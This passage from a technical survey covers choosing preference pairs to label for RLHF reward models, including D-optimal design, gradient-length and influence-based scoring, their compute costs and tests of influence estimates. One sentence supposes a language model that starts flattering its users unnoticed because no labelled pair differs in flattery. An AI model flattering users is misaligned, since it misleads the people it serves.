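A batch of 50 pairs cannot cover all the features of a reward model with 2,000 features, so without some starting information the determinant is zero for every batch. The usual remedy is to set M₀ to a small number λ for every feature. This makes the criterion depend on units again, and the choice of λ matters a good deal. With λ = 0.001 and gradients of length 1, a pair in a new direction multiplies the determinant by about 21 even if the model predicts its label with 98% confidence, while a copy of an evenly matched pair already in the batch only doubles it. So in the first rounds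 D-optimality behaves much like a diversity rule, and p hardly matters. Like expected gradient length, it also tends to favour gibberish.

### From information gain to gradient length

Bayesian statisticians start from a different quantity, the expected information gain. This is how much the labels are expected to reduce the entropy of the parameters, a measure of how uncertain they are. Kirsch and Gal show that many selection rules, including some proposed without mentioning information theory, approximate this quantity or a closely related one.

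If the parameters follow a normal distribution, their entropy is a constant minus half the logarithm of det M. The gain from a batch is therefore ½·log(det M / det M₀), and maximizing it is the same as D-optimality. A cruder approximation uses the fact that log(1 + x) is never more than x, which gives

½·log(det M / det M₀) ≤ ½·(s₁ + s₂ + …)

The right-hand side is a sum of separate scores, so it doesn't account for overlaps. Kirsch and Gal warn that any rule built on this sum can only pick the pairs with the highest individual scores. In the example, the left-hand side is higher for the mixed batch (1.39) than for the two copies (1.10), but the right-hand side is higher for the two copies (4.0) than for the mixed batch (3.1).

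If we also treat every entry of M₀ as equal, s becomes proportional to pq‖g‖², the expected squared gradient length. Using a diagonal approximation of the Fisher information, Kirsch and Gal prove a related result, that the information gain is, up to a constant, at most half the expected squared gradient length. A short gradient therefore limits how much information a label can add, but a long gradient doesn't guarantee that the label adds much.

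The sum is a good approximation when each s is small. At s = 0.1 the logarithm is 0.095, but at s = 4 it is only 1.6. Ranking pairs one by one is therefore most reliable late in the process, when a small batch adds little to a large dataset, and least reliable in the early rounds, when choosing well should help most.

The same analysis covers BADGE and BAIT, two selection rules for classifiers. BADGE approximates the information gain about the parameters, and BAIT approximates the gain about predictions. BADGE belongs to a group of methods that compute each gradient as if the model's favoured label were certain to be right, and Kirsch and Gal note that this biases the estimate. For a preference pair with p = 0.9, the true factor pq is 0.09, but the gradient under the favoured label has length 0.1‖g‖, so its square has a factor of only 0.01.

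All these equivalences rest on assumptions that are weakest when labels are scarce. The normal approximation needs enough data for the parameters to settle around one value, which Kirsch and Gal consider unlikely with few labels. The information in a pair is independent of its label only if the reward is linear in the parameters, as when a developer trains just the last layer, or if the developer approximates the curvature as though the reward were linear. For a general network, the probabilities should be averages over all plausible parameter values, but the formulas use a single value. Kirsch and Gal show that the rules are related, but they do not analyse how large the resulting errors are or show that any of the rules works.

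The linear assumption also implies that the approximate gain is the same before and after the labels are known, so a developer who could see every label in advance would choose the same batch. A pair's label affects later choices only by changing the estimate of θ, and therefore p.

### A guarantee for linear rewards

Proofs that bound the final model's error in active preference learning rely on simplifying assumptions. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known, fixed features, that features and weights have bounded size, and that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. Its algorithm picks one comparison at a time, choosing the prompt and two answers with the largest gᵀM⁻¹g, and then refits the weights. After T labels, it averages all its weight estimates and selects the highest-scoring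 answer for each prompt.

The rule is close to greedy D-optimality, but it leaves out the candidate's own pq. It can therefore choose a lopsided pair as readily as an even one if the lopsided pair's reward gap is uncertain enough. This helps guard against confident errors, but it wastes labels on pairs where the model's confident prediction is already correct.

The theorem bounds how far the selected answer's true reward can fall below the best answer's on any prompt. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of labels, so halving it takes four times as many labels. It also contains the square root of a factor κ, which grows as preferences become more lopsided and can be exponentially large. Bounds in earlier work contained κ itself.

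Das and colleagues also prove that choosing prompts at random can fail. Their construction has N prompts with two answers each. On all but one prompt, the better answer scores one unit higher on the first feature and the same on the second. On the odd prompt, the better answer scores half a unit lower on the first feature and 0.87 higher on the second. With N = 10,000 and 100 random labels, there is at least a 98% chance that the odd prompt is never drawn and every label favours the better answer. The fitted model then puts all its weight on the first feature and selects the wrong answer for the odd prompt, which loses 9.2 units of reward. The active rule selects the odd prompt as one of its first two queries, because labels on the ordinary prompts leave that prompt's reward gap the most uncertain.

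The example is correct, but it is persuasive because the theorem measures worst-case error. The model trained on randomly sampled data is right on 9,999 of 10,000 prompts, and most developers would be very happy with it. Worst-case error matters if the remaining prompt is, say, a request for medical advice where a mistake is dangerous. But it is a poor guide to average accuracy, which is what most experiments report.

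Das and colleagues proved the theorem for an algorithm that selects one pair at a time. For their experiments, they modified it to select batches and reduce computation. They report clear gains over random selection with GPT-2 on film reviews and with Gemma 2B on Anthropic's dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness.

### Labels where the winner is in doubt

In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Yao Zhao and Kwang-Sung Jun object to both D- and G-optimality because these criteria depend on how wide the confidence interval for a reward gap is, but not on where it lies. If the interval runs from 2 to 8, the first output is almost certainly better, and narrowing the interval won't change that. An interval from −0.5 to 0.7 is much narrower, but it includes zero, so either output could be better.

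Their goal is to predict the right winner for every pair in the pool. If they knew the true gaps, they would spread the labels so as to minimize the largest value of

(standard error of the gap) / |true gap|

which is G-optimality with each pair's error divided by the size of its gap. The square of the best achievable value, ρ*, measures how hard the particular pool is. Their first algorithm does not know the true gaps, so it estimates them in rounds, drops pairs whose winner is clear and concentrates on the rest. The leading term in the number of labels it needs is proportional to ρ*, apart from logarithmic factors. For gaps of bounded size, a lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve on ρ* by more than a constant factor. Das and colleagues' bound, by contrast, does not become smaller when the pool is easy.

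The bound is useless as a practical labeling budget. It includes a warm-up phase that, by the formula, would take more than five million labels for 100 pairs with 15 features at a 5% risk of failure. In a simulation of that size, Zhao and Jun used 75. The full algorithm also has to collect the labels from its main rounds a second time for the final fit, because the confidence bound is invalid if earlier answers influenced the choice of questions. The theorem does give a reason to take the size of the gap into account.

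Their second algorithm does this with a simple greedy rule. It selects the pair with the largest

D − |d|

where d is the estimated reward gap and D is the half-width of its confidence interval. Uncertainty sampling uses only |d|, and Das and colleagues' rule in effect uses only D. Once the interval excludes zero the score is negative, and the rule moves on to other pairs.

The greedy rule can need far fewer labels in a special case. Suppose there are k pairs, each depending on its own weight, and all the true gaps are 1 except for one small gap ε. Das and colleagues' rule labels all the pairs about equally often and needs on the order of k/ε² labels to settle every winner, while the greedy rule needs on the order of k + 1/ε². For k = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. But half of the greedy rule's labels go to the pair with the gap of 0.1,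 where labellers prefer the first output only 52.5% of the time. Any goal that counts every wrong winner equally will push labels towards near-ties in this way.

For the experiments on real preferences, Zhao and Jun froze a two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, used its embeddings as features and trained only a linear reward on top. They selected 50 pairs per round from Anthropic's dataset and averaged the results over 50 runs. The reward model predicted held-out preferences more accurately when the greedy rule chose its training pairs than when any of five alternatives did, including random choice, uncertainty sampling, D-optimal design and Das and colleagues' rule. D-optimal design did well early and then levelled off, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and came close to the greedy rule by the end. One would expect this pattern if D matters most at first and |d| later. On the Nectar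 dataset, uncertainty sampling matched the greedy rule in the later rounds.

They also tested whether the reward models choose good answers. For each of 1,000 new prompts, a language model wrote eight answers, the trained reward model picked one, and two larger reward models judged the pick. On average, the greedy rule did better than all five alternatives at three labelling budgets. Some of the confidence intervals included zero, however, and the margins over D-optimal design were smaller than the others. Since both judges were reward models, the test is not independent evidence about what people prefer.

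The simulation tested the first algorithm on 60 pairs with large gaps and 40 with very small ones. After both 10,048 and 20,000 labels, it had settled the winners of more pairs than any alternative. Uncertainty sampling did much worse than the rest because it used its labels on the small-gap pairs, which all lay along nearly the same direction. A pair counted as settled when its estimated gap exceeded the estimated uncertainty, which is close to what the algorithm optimizes, so the comparison somewhat favors it. The 20,000 labels also amount to an average of 200 per pair, far more than anyone would pay experts to provide.

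### Where the assumptions fail

Both sets of theorems assume fixed features. When developers fine-tune the whole reward model, the features change every round, and the g gᵀ terms from earlier rounds no longer measure how much information the old labels provide about the new parameters. Zhao and Jun kept their language model frozen partly for this reason. Das and colleagues extend their analysis to some non-linear reward models, and ActiveDPO, a selection rule for training the language model directly, computes its gradients from the model as it changes. Freezing the features is also risky, because the embedding may not represent a quality that matters, such as factual accuracy. In that case, no pair's gap gradient will reflect differences in accuracy, and the determinant can grow large while the reward model learns nothing about it.

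The formulas also depend on how labellers make mistakes. Under the Bradley–Terry model, errors become rare as the gap widens. If labellers instead follow the model but click on the wrong answer one time in ten, a label on an evenly matched pair carries 64% of the information that the formula assigns to it, and a label on a pair with a gap of 4, such as pair C in the previous section, carries only 11%. Designs that accept lopsided pairs because their gradients are long will therefore overvalue those pairs. Both papers allow other formulas for turning gaps into probabilities, but Zhao and Jun still assume that one set of weights generated all the labels. A single set may not fit people who disagree about what makes an answer good.

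Finally, the guarantees cover only the prompts and answers in the pool, but the language model trained on the reward will write new answers. Zhao and Jun leave open how a reward model's accuracy affects the language model that learns from it. With G-optimality and the Fisher information ratio, the developer can use the language model's current answers as targets, though these change as training goes on. Even then, the labels can only inform the reward model about features that differ within the candidate pairs. If the language model starts to flatter its users and no pair in the pool differs in flattery, no choice of pairs will reduce the variance of the weight on flattery.

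## Bringing the cost down for large language models

For a large reward model, it is impractical to compute full-size gradients, invert the Hessian, or retrain the model for every possible label. Researchers have found substitutes for each that need less compute, and a working system usually combines several. Each substitute leaves out some information that the exact score would use.

### One backward pass for both labels

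A neural network computes a score in a forward pass, which runs from the text to the output. A backward pass then works back through the layers to compute the gradient, which takes roughly twice as much computation as the forward pass. Uncertainty sampling needs only forward passes, while a naive program for expected gradient length would run two backward passes per pair, one for each possible label.

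One gradient computation per pair is enough, because the gradients for the two possible labels, −q·g and p·g, are both multiples of g. *Sharpe Ratio-Guided Active Learning for Preference Optimization in RLHF* (Belakaria, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) derives the same relation for DPO and uses it in a rule called SHARP, which is based on the Sharpe ratio, a comparison of an investment's average return with its risk. SHARP divides the average gradient length over the two labels by the standard deviation of that length, so a pair scores well only if both labels would move the model by similar amounts. The aim is to avoid pairs such as a sensible answer and a gibberish one, where only the implausible label produces a long gradient.

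Belakaria and colleagues show that the length of the gradient cancels out of this ratio, so the score can be computed without a backward pass. But gradient length was also what distinguished the rule from uncertainty sampling. If the two labels are equally likely, the average length is ½‖g‖ and the standard deviation is ½|p − q|·‖g‖, so the score is 1/|p − q|. A second version weights the labels by the model's own probabilities, which gives a score of 2√(pq)/|p − q|. Both scores rise steadily as p approaches one half, so both rank a pool exactly as uncertainty sampling does, and two answers that differ only by a comma are again ranked at the top. If DPO training starts from the reference model, every reward gap is zero in the first round and every pair has an infinite score.

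Developers can save computation without changing g by sharing work between pairs. The gap gradient is the gradient of one answer's score minus the gradient of the other's, so a developer can compute one gradient per answer and subtract. Ten answers to the same prompt form 45 pairs but need only 10 backward passes.

### Using only the last layer

Shen and colleagues avoid the backward pass by treating everything below the reward model's final layer as fixed. This makes the reward linear, so g is the difference between two feature vectors that the forward pass already computes. With 4,096 features, g takes up 16 kilobytes. The Fisher information matrix takes up 67 megabytes, small enough to invert exactly.

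Shen and colleagues' reward model is a small network with three hidden layers that takes embeddings from a frozen language model as input. They train the whole network on the labels, but the selection rule uses only the last layer. Retraining on 10,000 labels takes a few minutes on a GPU server, so they suggest small batches and frequent retraining.

They also speed up the search for a D-optimal batch. Their method starts from the whole pool instead of adding pairs one at a time. For each pair, it computes how quickly the determinant would fall if that pair counted for less, then selects the pairs with the largest effect. This effect is proportional to pq·gᵀM⁻¹g, where M now includes every pair in the pool, so a single matrix inversion is enough to rank them all. In the earlier example, the two copies of the accuracy comparison score 0.44 each and the length comparison scores 0.69. The method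 picks the length comparison and one copy, which is the best batch. If the pool held a hundred copies, however, each would score only 0.01, even though the first label on any of them would be as useful as before. The shortcut therefore undervalues common kinds of answer, which are often the ones the reward model will have to evaluate.

Using only the last layer ignores any change a label would make to how the network represents text. A pair that differs only in a quality the features barely capture gets a low score, even if training the lower layers on its label would have led the network to represent that quality. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on informative embeddings.

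### Gradients for LoRA parameters

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a compromise between using gradients for only the last layer and for the full model. It leaves each large weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product BA of two thin matrices. Training adjusts only B and A, so the gradient needs entries only for them. The rank is the number of columns in B and of rows in A. At rank 16, B and A together have 131,072 entries, while a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W has 16.8 million. A reward model in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and has 42 million LoRA parameters. Its gradient for one preference pair takes up 160 megabytes.

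If the developer will train the reward model with LoRA anyway, restricting the gradient to the LoRA parameters loses nothing, because the frozen weights will not change. It saves storage more than time, since the backward pass still has to run through the layers. LoRA usually starts with B at zero so that the model is initially unchanged, and while B is zero, the gradient for A is zero too. The scores in the first round therefore depend only on the gradient for B, which depends on A's random starting values.

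### Compressing gradients by random projection

At 160 megabytes each, the gradients for 15,000 pairs would fill 2.4 terabytes. Expected gradient length and influence can be computed from inner products alone, such as g·g for the squared length and t·g for the overlap with a target. Random projection replaces each gradient with a vector that has far fewer entries, while roughly preserving these inner products.

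Min and colleagues shuffle the entries of the gradient, multiply each one by +1 or −1 at random, divide the result into 65,536 equal bins and add up the entries in each bin. They use the same shuffle and signs for every gradient, which approximately preserves the inner products between gradients. For example, if a bin receives the entries 3 and 1 from one gradient and 1 and 2 from another, it should contribute 3×1 + 1×2 = 5 to the inner product. If the two random signs are equal, the bin totals are 4 and 3 (or −4 and −3), and their product is 12. If the signs differ, the totals are 2 and −1 (or −2 and 1), and their product is −2. The average of 12 and −2 is 5. Matching entries always get the same sign, so their products are unchanged, while the products of mismatched entries have their signs flipped half the time and largely cancel over thousands of bins.

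The remaining error is typically about 1/√k times the product of the two vectors' lengths, where k is the number of entries in the compressed vector. For 65,536 bins, that is 0.4%. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) projects LoRA gradients down to 8,192 numbers, which gives an error of about 1.1%. Errors of this size hardly affect an estimate of length, but they matter more for weak similarities. At 8,192 numbers, a pair whose gradient overlaps slightly with the target looks the same as an unrelated pair.

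The following sizes assume four bytes per number and a reward model with 8 billion parameters, whose last layer has 4,096 features.

| What the developer stores | Numbers per gradient | Size of one | Size of 15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 8 billion | 32 GB | 480 TB |
| LoRA gradient, rank 16 | 42 million | 160 MB | 2.4 TB |
| LoRA gradient in 65,536 bins | 65,536 | 256 KB | 3.8 GB |
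| LoRA gradient projected to 8,192 | 8,192 | 32 KB | 0.5 GB |
| Last-layer gradient | 4,096 | 16 KB | 0.25 GB |

Compression also saves time when a method needs the same gradient more than once. Min and colleagues, who use influence functions to find biased labels, needed 11.1 hours to compute and compress the gradients for 100,000 labelled pairs, or 0.4 seconds per pair. The influence estimates then took 92.3 seconds. Without compression, the gradients would have filled 15.6 terabytes, so the program had to discard and recompute them, and the run took 28.8 hours. In one of their two experiments, the estimates with and without compression had a correlation of 0.93.

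Projection preserves sums and differences, so a developer can compress one gradient per answer and subtract afterwards. However, the projected numbers no longer correspond to individual parameters. Shuffling the whole gradient also mixes the layers, so the developer can't correct for individual layers later. In an active learning loop, the stored gradients go out of date whenever the reward model is retrained and must be recomputed, at 0.4 seconds per pair.

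### Replacing the inverse Hessian

Multiplying in the right order saves some computation. To score 100,000 candidates against one target with tᵀH⁻¹g, a program can compute H⁻¹t once and then take one inner product per candidate. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, call this one of the main computational advantages of influence functions over retraining. This reordering doesn't help with the D-optimal score gᵀM⁻¹g, which multiplies the inverse by a different vector for every candidate.

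Besides being large, the Hessian may have negative curvature in some directions if training stopped early, and the influence formula then moves the parameters the wrong way. Grosse and colleagues instead use the Gauss–Newton matrix, which treats the network's outputs as linear in the parameters near their current values and never has negative curvature. For preference pairs, this matrix is the average of pq·g gᵀ over the labelled data, which is the Fisher information per pair. Grosse and colleagues also add a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction so that the inverse exists.

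With these changes, the estimate describes a model that learns the new label while staying close to its current predictions and parameters, rather than a model retrained from scratch. This is arguably the better estimate for a developer who continues training from the current model after each batch.

An iterative method called LiSSA can apply the inverse to a vector v without storing the matrix. For a single parameter with curvature c, it starts from r = v and repeatedly replaces r with v + (1 − c)·r, which converges to v/c. With v = 1 and c = 0.5, the values are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on towards 2. With c = 0.001, it takes about 3,000 steps to come within 5% of the answer. For a network, each step takes at least as much compute as a gradient, and Grosse and colleagues note that accurate results often require thousands of steps.

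#### DataInf

Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DataInf*, replace the iteration with a formula. They treat each layer separately and approximate its curvature by averaging the outer products ∇ℓ∇ℓᵀ, where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on one labelled example. Inverting the average plus λ is expensive. Inverting a single outer product plus λ is easy, thanks to the Sherman–Morrison formula. So they invert the terms one at a time and average the inverses:

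inverse ≈ average over old labels of (1/λ)·[I − ∇ℓ∇ℓᵀ/(λ + ‖∇ℓ‖²)]

Here I is the identity matrix. Multiplying by t on one side and g on the other leaves only inner products:

influence on the target ∝ (1/λ)·[tᵀg − average of (tᵀ∇ℓ)(∇ℓᵀg)/(λ + ‖∇ℓ‖²)]

DataInf's computation and memory both grow in proportion to the number of parameters in a layer. With exact inversion, memory grows with the square of that number and time with its cube. Because DataInf requires only inner products, it also works with compressed gradients, which is how Min and colleagues use it.

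DataInf averages inverses instead of inverting the average, and the two results can differ greatly. Suppose 10 of 1,000 old labels have gradients of length 10 along some direction, the other 990 have no component in it, and λ is 0.1. The average curvature along that direction is 1, or 1.1 with λ added, so the true inverse is 0.91. DataInf gives 9.9, because each of the 990 unrelated labels contributes 1/λ, or 10, to the average. The formula therefore overestimates by a factor of 11 how far a new label could move the model in a direction that ten old labels have already constrained. Using it to choose new labels may send labellers more comparisons of a kind they have already judged.

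Kwon and colleagues prove an upper bound on DataInf's error that grows with the square of the number of parameters in a layer, and they recommend the method for LoRA because its layers are small. They compared its estimates with exact influence values for RoBERTa-large, a text classifier small enough for the exact calculation. At LoRA ranks 1, 2 and 4, DataInf's estimates correlated better with the exact values than those from LiSSA or plain inner products, though the correlation generally fell as the rank rose. LiSSA was a weak competitor because they ran it for only 10 iterations. Min and colleagues use a far larger reward model with rank 16, and they concede that an exact comparison at that size is infeasible.

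DataInf also builds the curvature from the labels people gave. Grosse and colleagues advise against this and instead sample labels from the model's own predictions. For a preference pair that the first output won, the observed label contributes q²·g gᵀ to the curvature, whereas the Fisher information is pq·g gᵀ. If the model has fitted the label so well that p is 0.99, the observed version is too small by a factor of 99. An overfitted reward model would thus appear to have learned almost nothing from its old labels. For preference pairs, a developer can correct this without sampling by putting √(pq)·g into the formula in place of ∇ℓ.

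#### EK-FAC

Grosse and colleagues use a more detailed approximation called eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or EK-FAC. It works in four steps:

1. Treat the layers as unrelated, so that each has its own curvature matrix.
2. For one layer and one example, the gradient of the weight matrix is the product of two vectors, the layer's inputs a and the backward signal s that arrives at its outputs. Average a aᵀ and s sᵀ separately over the data, and use the Kronecker product of the two averages, which multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other, in place of the layer's curvature.
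3. Find the eigenvectors of the two small matrices, which are the directions along which each matrix only stretches or shrinks. Combining them gives a full set of directions for the layer's weights.
4. Measure the average squared gradient along each of these directions, add λ, and divide by the result to apply the inverse.

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the exact curvature matrix would take 1.1 petabytes. The two small matrices take 134 megabytes, and the measurements from step 4 add another 67 megabytes.

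Step 2 assumes that the size of the inputs is unrelated to the size of the backward signal. Suppose a layer has one weight, and its input a and backward signal s are both 1 on one example and both 3 on another. The true average of a²s² is 41, but multiplying the separate averages of a² and s² gives only 25. Step 4 corrects this by measuring the 41 directly. In larger layers, the directions still depend on that assumption, and the method ignores all interactions between layers. The eigenvectors take a lot of computation, but a program computes them only once per model, which means once per round in an active learning loop, and can reuse them for every target and candidate.

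A developer who has already compressed the gradients to 8,192 numbers may need neither method. The curvature matrix then takes up 268 megabytes, and a GPU can invert it directly, as Lin and colleagues do. The result contains the projection's errors, but it accounts for interactions between layers and avoids the swap that makes DataInf inaccurate in well-covered directions.

### One training step in place of retraining

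The cheapest way to deal with curvature is to leave it out. The influence of a label on a target then reduces to an inner product of two gradients, which is also the first-order effect of a single plain training step on that label. With a learning rate of η, the two retrained models that expected error reduction requires become

θ₁ = θ + ηq·g and θ₂ = θ − ηp·g

and the target's reward gap moves by ηq·tᵀg or −ηp·tᵀg. For a pool of 10,000 pairs, 20,000 training runs shrink to 10,000 pairs of gradients and some multiplication.

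A single step ignores how strongly the old labels constrain the parameters. Ignoring this also distorted the influence estimates for Koh and Liang's digit classifier. The step also depends on the parameters' units, as expected gradient length does.

Estimating future error from the model's own confidence, as Roy and McCallum did, creates another problem. The two possible steps move a target's gap in opposite directions, and their average is zero. If the model is undecided about the target pair, a move either way makes it more confident, so the estimated error falls. But under the logarithmic loss, if the gap is larger than about 1.5, the confidence lost in one direction outweighs the confidence gained in the other, and the estimated error rises. A label then looks harmful merely because it affects pairs the model already predicts confidently. The average squared movement, which is proportional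 to pq(tᵀg)², doesn't have this problem.

### Gradient length and answer length

Gradient length depends partly on text length. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work on instruction tuning which found that longer training texts have smaller gradients. Ranking pairs by raw gradient length would then favour short answers, and labellers would see few of the long, detailed ones that users of a question-answering system may prefer. When describing their own experiments, however, Lin and colleagues say that longer responses tend to have larger gradients, which creates the opposite bias.

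A longer answer can produce a larger or smaller gradient, depending on whether the training loss sums or averages over tokens (words or parts of words). If the gradients of individual tokens pointed in unrelated directions, the size of their sum would grow with the square root of the number of tokens, and the size of their average would shrink by the same factor. Going from 100 tokens to 400 would double the sum and halve the average. Instruction tuning usually averages the loss over tokens, while DPO uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is a sum. A reward model that reads its score from the end of the text does neither, so a developer would have to measure the direction of the length bias before correcting it.

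Lin and colleagues scale every gradient to length 1 before computing the selection score. This removes the effect of text length, but it also discards the size of the change, which the gradients were meant to measure. If a developer scales the gap gradient, expected gradient length becomes 2pq, so the method reduces to uncertainty sampling. It also no longer screens out near-duplicates, because scaling makes their tiny gap gradients as long as all the others. D-optimal design loses less, since it still uses the directions of the gradients to avoid redundant pairs.

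Scaling each answer's gradient to unit norm before subtracting keeps the difference near zero for near-duplicate answers, but it distorts other pairs. If two gradients point the same way and one has twice the norm of the other, their difference after scaling is zero, although a label on that pair would move the model. A milder correction would divide each gradient by the average gradient norm for texts of similar length, which would preserve differences between answers of the same length.

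### Scoring part of the pool

None of these methods reduces the number of candidates. The simplest way to do that is to score only a random sample of the pool. Shen and colleagues draw 500 prompts with 10 answers each in every round. If annotators may compare answers to different prompts, this gives about 25 million possible comparisons (counting each in both orders), and Shen and colleagues score a random 20,000 of them. Lin and colleagues generate three answers to each of 1,000 random prompts and select 50 of the resulting 3,000 pairs. Belakaria and colleagues score one large batch at a time and label the highest-scoring part of it.

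Developers can score only a random sample of the pool and still keep most of the benefit. Suppose the scores in a pool of 100,000 pairs follow a normal distribution and the developer wants 100 pairs. The best 100 in the whole pool have an average score 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, while the best 100 in a random sample of 10,000 average 2.7. The sample therefore gives 79% of the score advantage over random choice for a tenth of the computation. Losing the rest may matter little, since the highest scores often belong to gibberish or to cases where the approximations fail. Sampling is a bigger problem when important pairs are rare. If only one pair in the pool tests a particular dangerous mistake, a 10% sample has a 90% chance of missing it.

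Prefiltering with a rule that needs less compute covers more of the pool on the same compute budget, but it also excludes any useful pairs that rule overlooks. If uncertainty sampling chooses which pairs get a gradient, it filters out the pairs the reward model confidently misranks before the gradient-based rule can score them.

### When scoring pays for itself

Scoring saves money when

pool size × scoring cost per pair + extra retraining < labels saved × price per label

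Lin and colleagues argue that human annotation typically costs far more than the computation for selecting data, but they give no prices, so the ones below are assumptions. If scoring a pair costs $0.002, scoring a pool of 100,000 pairs costs $200. Ignoring the cost of retraining, the rule recovers that $200 if it saves 4 labels from experts who charge $50 each, or 2,000 labels from crowdworkers at $0.10. At the 0.4 seconds per pair that Min and colleagues report, $0.002 per pair amounts to $18 per hour of computing, which leaves room for larger models and longer answers.

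With several rounds of selection, each retrained model needs new gradients, so scoring the full pool in ten rounds costs $2,000. If a training run costs $50, the nine additional runs add $450. The total of $2,450 would buy 49 expert labels, or about 5% of a budget of 1,000. A selection rule that makes labels slightly more informative could recover that. With crowdworkers, the same 1,000 labels cost only $100, and a single round of scoring costs twice as much as the labels. A developer using crowdworkers should spend the $200 on 2,000 more labels instead.

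The labels saved by expected model change must be counted relative to the best cheap alternative as well as to random choice. Uncertainty sampling needs only a forward pass for every pair, which is about a third of the computation, so computing the gradients adds about $133 to the cost of a single round. To justify that expense, expected model change has to save at least three more expert labels than uncertainty sampling would. If it chooses worse pairs than uncertainty sampling, it costs more overall, whatever the price of a label.

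Scoring also takes time. At 0.4 seconds per pair, scoring 100,000 pairs takes 11 hours on hardware like that of Min and colleagues, and the experts have nothing to label in the meantime. The developer can spread the work over more machines, or score the next batch while the experts judge the current one. But scores computed during labeling come from a reward model that has not yet learned from the current batch, so the rule may select more pairs of the same kind.

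## Influence measured on labels already collected

Researchers usually test influence functions on datasets that are already fully labeled. They train a model, delete some examples, retrain, and compare the actual change with the predicted one. These tests don't involve choosing what to label, so accurate predictions would not prove that influence is useful for active learning. But ranking pairs by their estimated effect requires estimates that are at least roughly right, so inaccurate predictions would count against using influence this way.

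### Deleting one example at a time

Koh and Liang got their encouraging neural network result on a very small network. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, ran the same kind of test on larger image classifiers. For one test image at a time, they took the 40 training images with the highest influence scores, deleted each in turn and continued training from the finished model. They then computed the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes in the test image's loss. This correlation is 1 if the deletions fall in the same order by predicted change as by actual change, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

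On handwritten digits, for the test image with the highest loss, the correlation fell from 0.87 for a network with 2,600 parameters to 0.51 for one with 44,000 and 0.22 for the much deeper ResNet-50. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, it was below 0.15. The decline was not uniform, since on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the correlation was between 0.42 and 0.69 for four of the five networks. In a small network, the estimates were much better for the most influential examples than for ordinary ones, which helps somewhat because a selection rule uses only the top of the ranking.

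The test partly explains the ImageNet result. When Basu and colleagues trained their model for two more passes over the whole dataset without deleting anything, the loss on one test image changed by 0.68. Changes of that size easily hide the effect of deleting one photograph in 1.2 million.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argued that influence functions do make accurate predictions, but not of retraining. They traced the disagreement to five causes:

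1. Retraining from scratch can end at a different minimum from training that continues from the finished model.
2. The constant λ in the influence formula keeps the parameters near their old values, and ordinary training has no such restraint.
3. If the developer stopped training early, any further training also fits all the other examples more closely.
4. The formula treats the response to a deletion as a straight line.
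5. Methods such as LiSSA only approximate the inverse Hessian.

The first three causes accounted for most of the disagreement, and none of them is an error in the calculation. Bae and colleagues therefore defined another standard of comparison, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It describes a model that unlearns one example while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to their current values. On handwritten digits, the influence estimates had these rank correlations with the three alternatives:

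| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continued training | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With 20 random deletions per network, correlations of 0.2 in either direction can easily arise by chance, but the difference between the last column and the other two is too large to explain that way.

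In active learning, influence estimates can mispredict a label's effect when the developer continues training from the current model after each batch, though they seem well suited to this setup. Continued training also fits the old labels more closely, which can change the predictions more than the example in question does. To get the effect that the formula predicts, the developer would have to penalize changes to the old predictions, which the standard selection loop does not do. The error from the formula's linear approximation also grew sharply as Bae and colleagues deleted more examples, so the effect of a whole batch is harder to predict than that of a single label.

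### Retraining on random halves

Newer tests delete many examples at once, so the effect stands out from the noise. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) describes the usual measure, the linear datamodeling score. A researcher draws random subsets of the training data, often halves, retrains the model several times on each and averages the results. The prediction for a subset is the sum of the influence scores of the examples in it. The score is the rank correlation between predictions and results across the subsets, averaged over many test examples.

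Vary and colleagues fine-tuned the small version of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on random halves of 4,656 passages of text. With five training runs per half, EK-FAC estimates averaged over ten models scored 0.464. Random differences between training runs lower such scores. If v is the variance of this noise divided by the variance of the real effect, and R is the number of runs per subset, then

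measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + v/R)

For GPT-2, v was about 0.39, so removing the noise would raise the score only to about 0.48. For an image classifier on CIFAR-10, v was 3.43, so the correlation measured with a single run per subset would be less than half the true one.

The formula also helps explain the poor results for single deletions. If the effects of examples are additive and the noise stays the same, deleting single images from CIFAR-10's 50,000 produces effects with 12,500 times less variance than deleting random halves. Even a perfect estimate would then have a correlation of only about 0.005 with the results of retraining from scratch on a new random seed.

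A score near 0.48 is useful but modest. If the effects of individual examples are additive, the score also approximates the correlation for single examples, and a developer who picked the examples with the highest estimates would get roughly half the benefit of a perfect ranking. Averaging over ten models also multiplies the compute needed for every selection round.

The effect of several groups of training data together is not always the sum of their separate effects. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* gives an example with four groups arranged in two pairs, where training succeeds only if it includes at least one group from each pair. All four groups are equally important, so adding their scores gives the same prediction for any two of them, even though training on two groups from the same pair always fails. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) checked influence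 estimates by training 270 small language models with different groups of sentences removed. It warns of a similar problem, that the effect of redundant sentences may appear only when the whole group is removed. It also cautions that influence scores that pass such a check may not predict how large the effect of retraining will be.

### Finding flipped labels in a reward model's data

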